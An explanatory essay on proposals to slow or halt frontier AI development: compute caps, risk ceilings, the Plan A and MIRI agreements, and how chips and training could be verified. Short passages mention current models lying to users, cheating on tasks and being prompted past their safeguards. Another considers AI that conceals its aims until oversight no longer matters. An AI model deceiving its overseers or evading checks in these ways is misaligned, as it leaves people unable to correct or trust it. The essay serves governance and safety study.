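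Training could then resume under one of two rules. Under the first, a company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, most of which it would have to publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The second rule, a much longer version of Amodei's wait, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress most if AI does speed up AI research, so people who doubt that it will could support the rule and expect to lose little.

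The last option limits danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling, for example 1 percent a month. That figure comes from a hypothetical case in which a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers the chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 percent a month, the total would reach 40 percent in about 17 months:

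1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The AI Futures Project admits that this ceiling is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk ceiling gives companies a reason to choose safer methods as well as slower ones, but it depends on the assessors' judgement, which companies will try to sway and a hostile government could abuse. In August the group thought a risk ceiling was probably the ideal system. By December, Lifland was recommending limits on research compute instead, at least for now.

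Larsen and Dean worked out such a limit in November. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it helps to make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

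*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains why the cap covers experiments as well as large training runs. If the government delays only the training runs, unused software improvements pile up. This is a form of overhang, meaning chips or methods that accumulate under restrictions and would suddenly speed up AI development if the restrictions ended. Rivals could also steal the unused improvements.

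The compute for extra safety research could also come from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who can take a limited amount of compute from customers and delay each new capability for a limited time. In a scenario where a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving customers' compute into safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers it by at most one more percentage point. The model rules out long delays, so its results don't cover long halts, but they suggest that in a short slowdown, the amount of safety research may matter more than a few extra months.

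### How long one country can hold back

How long the United States can slow AI development depends partly on China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress depends on American work, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Scher and colleagues estimate only about six months. On either estimate, domestic limits can last perhaps a year at most before the government has to loosen them or let China take the lead.

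Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers a more important advantage than a few months of research. As AI systems take over more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could regain speed quickly. Much of this argument depends on American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, continuing to work.

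Racing ahead might not preserve the United States' lead over China. American companies cannot yet protect their models against theft by a capable foreign state, so China might obtain a powerful system soon after an American company built it. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could leave the United States further ahead at the stage that matters most.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2026 that even limited or temporary restraint can matter. For example, the AI Futures Project's hypothetical fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent would be worth a great deal, even though the danger would remain very high. Governments could also use a short slowdown to learn which audits work while mistakes still do fairly little harm, and might build on that experience in a later treaty. But a slowdown makes patients wait longer for treatments and may shrink the lead over China,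 and a government that slows down too early may have less room to do so later. Leicht thinks that halting progress and resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he mostly emphasizes domestic law. Lifland expects this to take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. If Amodei is right about how soon researchers can make advanced AI safe, his modest measures might work. Nobody has yet shown that a year or two would be enough, and Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it.

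### Plan A and a delay to 2040

An international agreement could buy years, possibly decades, because it would also hold back rivals who would otherwise catch up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes such an agreement in a detailed scenario, which the group calls Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040.

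Plan A begins with a pause, after which training resumes under joint rules. To make the pause credible without shutting data centres down, the governments modify them so that their chips can run existing models but not train new ones. They also require AI researchers to publish their work, and each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's compute if the deal collapses.

Under the agreement, the governments restrict robot production as well as AI progress, yet in the scenario's economic model the average person's real wealth still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If that were even roughly right, a slowdown would be much less of an economic sacrifice than it sounds. The estimate depends on AI systems far more productive than today's, so Plan A would still allow a lot of AI development.

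The extra years would let governments test and revise complicated rules, such as risk ceilings, which they could hardly establish during a one-year domestic slowdown. But a longer agreement leaves more chips unavailable for AI development. The AI Futures Project compares these chips to "dry tinder", because companies might use them all at once if the agreement dissolved.

Preparation would also make a pause less disruptive. If a crisis forced the two governments to stop before they had modified the data centres, each might have to turn off most of its AI chips. In the story, the treaty comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group accepts that the real order may be the reverse. In December, Lifland recommended an immediate American pause on AI research, partly to show China that the United States was serious. Under this plan, if China still refused a deal, the United States would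 resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

One reader of *AI 2040* thought it neglected politics. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 national leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and link it to relations with China, whereas most politicians now treat these as separate issues. The reader also asked why a government alarmed enough to sign such a treaty would not nationalise the companies. The question is fair, because the plan aims to preserve choices and nationalisation would concentrate control of AI further.

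### The MIRI agreement and a halt for decades

The MIRI agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. Scher and colleagues think a deal between those two countries alone, without worldwide enforcement, would last only until the next most advanced country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

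Its central rule limits the total computation used in a training run. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The upper limit is strict enough that some models below the frontier in 2025 had already exceeded it, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

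To enforce the rule, the coalition would find existing AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside those facilities. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit matters because, if each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 chips need little more than a day.

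People could go on using existing models, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the coalition would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and estimate that they would directly affect thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. They also concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, expose sensitive information, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of such abuse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology.

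Scher and colleagues would introduce these measures in stages. Governments could begin with those that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, then add stronger restrictions as political support grew. This gradual start resembles Lindblom's small steps, but they also warn against waiting, because more chips will spread to more places, states may build secret facilities, and models may become dangerous enough that limiting training is no longer enough.

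That last problem may already be close. A year after the treaty appeared, Parekh described AI as doing most of the work of building new models while people supervise. If so, a coalition that signed the agreement today could no longer rely mainly on training limits. It would also have to decide who may use the strongest existing models and for what, which would be much more intrusive than the original design.

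### Better algorithms and shrinking limits

The main technical objection to compute limits is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year. To keep capabilities level, the coalition would have to divide its limit by three each year. After about four years, the ban would start at 10²² FLOP, a size that originally needed no approval.

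The limit on private clusters would erode in the same way. After two and a half years, one chip could do what 16 could do at the start, and eventually ordinary home computers might be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

This is the reason for the research restrictions. If the calculation needed falls by a factor a each year, the number of years before a limit becomes 100 times weaker is:

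T = ln 100 / ln a

The first row below uses the historical estimate, and the others show what slower research would achieve:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until the limit is 100 times weaker |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 1.2 times | 25 |
| 1.1 times | 48 |

A halt lasting decades is therefore plausible only if governments suppress most algorithmic progress, which is harder to control than chips, or keep tightening the limits on chips until they cover machines that ordinary people own.

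Progress may also come in sudden jumps that averages hide. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could weaken the agreement with little warning. Developers can also already get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not survive if an approach that needed few chips succeeded. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but would become less reliable the longer governments waited.

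The AI Futures Project's reply relies more on limiting compute. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a cap on research compute slows the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models. The cap removes the need for a list of forbidden topics, but it leaves gaps. A company might ask an outside customer to run experiments or produce training data for it, so the group would have companies promise not to buy or use such data. People can also have good ideas without a computer, and a government outside the agreement can use its own chips to test any that leak.

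The two replies make a good case that compute limits can hold for several years if governments act while frontier training still needs large clusters, but neither shows that limits can hold indefinitely. Several years may be enough for a short slowdown. A halt of several decades requires either a durable way to restrain research or early success in making advanced AI safe.

### What governments have adopted so far

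In the United States, nearly all of this remains a proposal. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 that encourages them to admit independent evaluators. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. California has had a frontier AI law, SB 53, since 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not limit how fast they may proceed.

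Other AI companies welcomed Amodei's November essay or published similar ideas. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law to burden smaller rivals. He argued that a big company with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot. Amodei's plan covers only companies near the frontier, which partly answers this objection. A waiting period would also probably burden the leading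 company most, since it has the most to gain from its newest model. But some safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting such models may leave a real danger unaddressed, but covering them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

Sacks would leave more to the companies and the courts. He argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI developers, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability works well when a product injures some people and the maker can compensate them and fix the fault, but it protects much less against a disaster that leaves no working court to award damages. Sacks considers such fears exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers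 to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Londono (2026) reports in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the newly elected Congress have shown an appetite for strict AI rules, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The treaties are further off. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Their staged version would begin with confidence-building measures like the hotline, which does not yet require either country to count its chips.

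## How each side could verify that the others comply

Neither the United States nor China is likely to pause just because the other promises to, since a country that pauses alone may fall behind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who cannot trust each other both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Verification, meaning the inspections, hardware and records that parties use to check on one another, can allow deals that suspicion would otherwise prevent. Late in the Cold War, for example, new ways of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

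Governments also need verification to revise an agreement. If AI systems keep getting more capable after the parties limit training, someone may be cheating, or everyone may be obeying a limit that is too loose. Governments need reliable records to know whether to enforce the limit or change it. The same records would make it less risky for a government to loosen a rule and let some research resume, because it could see what its rival was doing.

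### From declarations to searches

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers have to check that declared uses of AI chips are reported accurately and follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. The main proposals approach this in much the same order.

Verification begins with every organisation that owns or runs a large number of AI chips declaring to the verifiers where the chips are and what they are used for. A list of data centres could also be used to pick military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

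Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, through packaging and shipping, to a data centre. This would be fairly easy because the industry depends on so few suppliers: ASML, TSMC, and the only three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that tracking would work today. If it failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

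Next, governments gather the chips at sites that the other side can inspect, which Plan A calls "whitesites". Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none have left. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If they could not establish what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off, and the inspectors would then only need to confirm that it stayed off.

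Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because the evidence is so valuable. No company wants to hand its best model to a rival government to prove that it trained the model legally. One solution is a small computing centre that both sides help to secure. The verifiers supply and run the equipment, so they can trust its results, while the inspected side guards the exits, so almost nothing except a verdict can leave. Baker and colleagues describe checks that could work roughly like this:

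1. A company declares a training run and submits its code, data and intermediate results to the centre.
2. The centre reruns randomly chosen pieces of the training and compares the results with those that the company declared.
3. Sensors at the company's data centre measure how much power the chips draw, which gives an estimate of how much calculation they did.
4. The verifiers compare that estimate with the declared work. A large surplus suggests that the chips were also doing something else.

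Finally, verifiers search for chips that nobody declared. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Satellite images can help find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100 chips) in its sample of images, but missed all four smaller ones.

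Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for secret data centres will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. Even today, they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal. This is a good reason to track chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, instead of relying on finding hidden sites later. If no new chips go missing, verifiers only have to look for those that disappeared before the agreement began.

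### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers. Each could in principle check compliance by itself, so the others could still work if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
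| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use and other signals, and trusted chips check the declared work | Needs research and large-scale manufacturing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, with or without cooperation | Already exists |

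If the layers were independent, a violation with an even chance of escaping each one would have a 1-in-64 chance of escaping all six. With just the three layers that rely on people, the chance would be 1 in 8. In practice the layers would probably not be fully independent, because one government may control the chips, buildings and employees, and could try to weaken several layers at once.

The verification layers that rely on people are the most ready, but they may also weaken soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, each of them a potential witness. As AI does more of the work, a secret project would need fewer people, though still some to build and maintain its data centre.

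Security features inside the chips could eventually provide the most precise evidence. But independent researchers have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security, sometimes on small budgets, and engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Technicians can instead attach some types of separate taps and sensors to existing chips, but a precise system might need millions of these devices.

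Estimates differ on how long it would take to make verification possible. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre calculations today but could after five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, puts the preparation time for its monitoring technology at one to two years. The two estimates may rest on different standards. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies can spread training across many small sites and that governments will want to keep some of their AI work secret. Even after five years, they expect little success in verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies don't want rivals to examine.

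Money should not be the main obstacle. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the first round of hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Funders have so far spent far less. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

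Governments that signed an agreement soon would have to begin with blunt rules. Inspectors can already confirm that chips are in a building and switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that inspectors cannot be everywhere at once. A rule that lets companies train some models and forbids others needs much better instruments. A complete stop is therefore easier to verify than a carefully regulated slowdown, but the slowdown would give up fewer of AI's benefits.

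### Tests on real hardware

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model. Kimpson fitted software to recognise this permitted work, without giving it any examples of training, and then tested it on a day of recordings with short bursts of training hidden among ordinary use. The software detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

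Earlier experiments had taught software to recognize training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy with this method, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent. Both did worse when the training was disguised in a way new to the software, and in one case detection fell to 43 percent. Software that learns only the permitted work doesn't need examples of every disguise. However, Kimpson did not test the disguise that had been hardest to detect in the earlier experiments.

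The new result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. If each chip in a 100,000-chip data centre raised false alarms at the rate Kimpson measured, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could combine signals from many chips to cut the number, but Kimpson did not test this.

The monitoring software can miss hidden training if its recordings of permitted work are incomplete or someone has corrupted them. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the software by running training that it should detect. Without such checks, the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the other side is complying.

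Other layers have been tested less. Britain's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using a security feature that lets one party test another's model without seeing its contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that both sides could check it later, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

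### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project expects any secret AI project that broke the agreement to be small. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are at sites the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and governments should be able to trace most of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

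Nobody has yet used public information to track AI chips as completely as Plan A assumes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (about 78 percent) to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings that hold only 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller effort would leave around a million chips, about 5 percent, unaccounted for. To do as well as Plan A assumes, governments would need access to private records, and those records would have to be accurate.

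A covert project would probably control only some of the missing chips. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and one member of the group thinks an American project could divert about as much. The group calculates that, because compute drives progress, even a country that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The same member still sees an around 20 percent risk that a covert project will overtake the permitted ones, or come close enough to force them to speed up.

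These percentages are only reassuring if the total does not grow too much. If verifiers miss a share e of C chips, the number of hidden chips is:

H = e × C

The table below assumes that e stays at 0.5 percent and, as before, that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The third column shows how long the hidden chips would take to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the size at which two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban a training run.

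| Chips in the world | Hidden chips at 0.5% | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Error that would keep hidden chips at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 100,000 | 116 days | 0.5% |
| 200 million | 1 million | 12 days | 0.05% |
| 2 billion | 10 million | 28 hours | 0.005% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's count, and the second is close to the stock that the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029. Each time the world's chips increase tenfold, verification has to become ten times more accurate to keep the number of hidden chips constant. Better algorithms make the task harder. If the number of chips doubled every year and the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three, the tolerable error would shrink by a factor of six every year.

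Chips that disappeared before the agreement are a less severe problem because their number does not grow. If 100,000 are hidden when there are 20 million in total, they become a much smaller share once there are two billion. The danger grows at the sites inspectors already know about. If inspectors can't account for 0.5 percent of the computation there, every new data centre adds to the amount that could be illicit.

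The threat from a covert project depends partly on the type of agreement. Plan A lets permitted projects improve, so a covert project with a fixed share of the world's compute should stay far behind them. Under a halt like the MIRI agreement, permitted projects stop improving, so a covert project needs only enough chips to pass the level they had reached.

### Opening up the research

Under Plan A, researchers would have to publish their work, a requirement the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency". Outsiders could read the same training code, designs and results as a company's own researchers, and run the same experiments. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies would protect the model weights, even from their own researchers.

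Ajeya Cotra, who assesses AI risks at the research organisation METR, argues for this on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had recently questioned four leading companies for a report on the risk that people lose control of AI. Its staff had to decide in advance what to ask and show why each question was relevant. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had learned. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to auditing a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

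If the research were open, outsiders could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could see which companies were doing it. The rules would not have to cover every case exactly, because researchers at rival companies have the knowledge and the motive to object when someone breaks the spirit of a rule. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that a government or army depends on.

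Cotra concedes that this is "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system, in which outside auditors see more than the public does, and thinks it could still achieve a lot.

Openness would also help covert projects. A member of the AI Futures Project has made rough estimates of how much, assuming that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computation that goes into training. A covert project could get the second half only by obtaining the finished weights. If a is the share of algorithms and data that leaks and w is the share of weights that leaks, the total is:

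L = 0.5a + 0.5w

| Degree of openness | Algorithms and data that leak | Weights that leak | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read almost all the research | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors send out edited reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

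If these guesses are right, even strict secrecy lets some progress leak, while full openness gives cheats about five times as much. Whether openness is worth this depends largely on how many chips the cheats have. A project with half a percent of the world's compute might stay far behind even if it could read everyone's research, but one with 5 percent might not. This is partly why Plan A favors improving AI by adding chips over finding better algorithms.

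The MIRI agreement takes almost the opposite approach and restricts the research itself. That makes sense for a halt, because when nobody may build more capable systems, new methods for building them mainly help people who break the rules. Plan A permits continued development, so outside critics are more useful under it. Sharing research is also hard to reverse, because rivals would keep what they had already read.

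### What inspectors cannot see

Even perfect inspections would reveal only what people have done. A government could obey every rule while planning to leave the agreement, and inspectors counting its chips would find nothing wrong. An alarm is also weak evidence of bad intentions. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which is investigated and may turn out to be an honest mistake.

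Inspectors also cannot show that a permitted method is safe. Baker and colleagues stress that verifiers could prove that a model was trained with less than a set amount of computation, or scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, without knowing whether the rule addressed the real danger. Scher and Thiergart add that it may be very difficult to protect the verification system against highly capable AI. If both countries trained models by the same permitted method, and it produced AI that concealed its aims, inspectors could report full compliance at every site until the AI no longer needed to conceal them.

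## What the extra time has to produce

A delay keeps AI decisions revisable only if it leaves people better able to notice and correct mistakes. Its supporters hope that safety research will make advanced AI less dangerous, that governments will become able to respond to it, and that the public will deliberate about what society wants from it. These goals require different conditions, so a delay that helps researchers may do little for governments or voters.

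### Safety work against elapsed time

One of Plan A's authors has argued that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value, because a well-run five-year delay might lower the risk of an AI takeover much more than a badly run ten-year delay.

The argument is that solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and no treaty could delay AI development for that long. But large numbers of capable AI systems might do the work in a few years. Developers should therefore move fairly quickly to the most capable systems they can safely control, then use them to work on safety.

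Researchers also need to study the right kind of system. If governments had halted AI before the transformer was invented in 2017, safety researchers would have spent the pause on older designs and might have had to throw out most of their results when the transformer arrived.

Finally, a slowdown lets developers accept methods that are safer but less efficient. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people and other programs can monitor. A model that reasoned only in internal numbers might get more done with the same chips, but nobody could read its reasoning. In a race, companies will be tempted to switch to the more efficient design. Under a verified agreement, they could all give it up and use more chips to reach the same ability, an extra cost that AI researchers call a safety tax. The chance to use safer methods is probably the most dependable benefit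 of a slowdown, since it does not require a discovery.

The same author has estimated the chance of a great future in three cases:

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run | 95% |
| A ten-year slowdown under harsh compute caps, with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The first two cases last equally long, so the author attributes the whole 45-point difference between them to how people use the time. These numbers are one person's judgements, based on beliefs about how hard alignment is and how much AI can help with it, neither of which anyone has measured.

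The 95 percent also assumes that the slowdown goes as planned, although the author thinks an international slowdown has about an even chance of breaking down or badly decaying within ten years. Suppose that an attempt at Plan A succeeds with probability q, and that a failed attempt is no better than having no slowdown. The chance of a great future is then:

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.75q

If q is one half, this comes to about 58 percent. That is still far above 20 percent, but only a little above the estimate for the crude slowdown, and it would be lower if a failed treaty left the world in more danger than before.

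Gan shows how safety research would have to be measured. In this model, safety knowledge builds up over time, and each equal addition halves the monthly risk of catastrophe. Without any protection, the final and most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If a company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. It can meet the regulator's limit within that time only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

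Gan's main policy is to do the safety research first. Because compute doubles every six months, a company that spends a year on safety can then repeat its original development schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest to serve customers or do more safety work. One version of this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. But Gan takes these numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not independent evidence for the group's views.

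### Whether to build the systems worth studying

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would halt progress much earlier, before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Developers have not yet solved much easier problems, since current models still lie to users and cheat on tasks, and users can still prompt them to bypass their safeguards. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt lasting decades in case five years was not enough.

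The two camps disagree about whether AI will go through a stage where it is capable enough to do difficult alignment research but still weak enough to control. Plan A depends on such a stage. People who favour a full halt tend to think that any system able to do the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who use AI to work on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people already well on their way to building it are unlikely to listen. Still, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks it has a chance of producing evidence that persuades world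 leaders to stop completely.

One critic of MIRI's treaty thinks it would also slow alignment research, since researchers need strong models both as assistants and as objects of study. A defender replied that a government safety team could ask the treaty's governing body for more compute, and that independent experts could check whether the team needed it. This would work only if officials could tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Plan A assumes in the 50 percent case that they cannot.

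### Governments that can use what researchers learn

Even excellent safety research will not help much if nobody in authority can act on it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group hopes a slower pace would ease several problems, including governments having too little time to work out their policies.

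Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. He would rather muddle through, with precautions against a narrow set of risks such as biological attack. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan is the most plausible way for muddling through to succeed. It predicts that without a slowdown, developers would have a few months at most to try different alignment strategies before handing control to AI. With a slowdown, they would have ten more years to experiment, and governments could try out different kinds of regulation.

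This is close to Lindblom's own argument, as long as governments run the trials and learn from the errors. To do that, they would need staff who could judge a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), records of what had gone wrong before, and officials who had practised shutting a system down.

Governments' record from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and so far they have been quicker to improvise than to build anything lasting. California has its incident-reporting law and Britain its AI Security Institute, but Congress did not pass a law in response to Amodei's September call. Mowshowitz points to the slowdown that followed the White House's response to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as evidence that governments can act when something alarms them.

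Mowshowitz cites the Covid-19 pandemic to show that policies can go from unthinkable to normal within weeks, as lockdowns and huge cash payments did. He had not expected the lockdowns to continue without either solving the problem or collapsing, and he thinks more planning in the first two months would have been extremely valuable. An AI pause could also continue without solving the problem if governments agreed to stop but had not decided what they needed to learn before starting again.

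Plan A's scenario includes a good example of the decisions governments would face. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. The economic value could be enormous, but regulators approve models by testing them before release, and those tests would be of little use if the model kept changing afterwards. Chinese regulators consider the research acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban.

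A critic asks in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* why anyone should expect such bargaining to produce wise decisions. One of Plan A's authors replied that countries would have to "muddle through and handle things on a case by case basis", and that this would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but ten years of bargaining would not automatically make later decisions better. Governments would also have to publish their reasons, check later whether they had been right, and be willing to reverse a ban or a permission that turned out badly.

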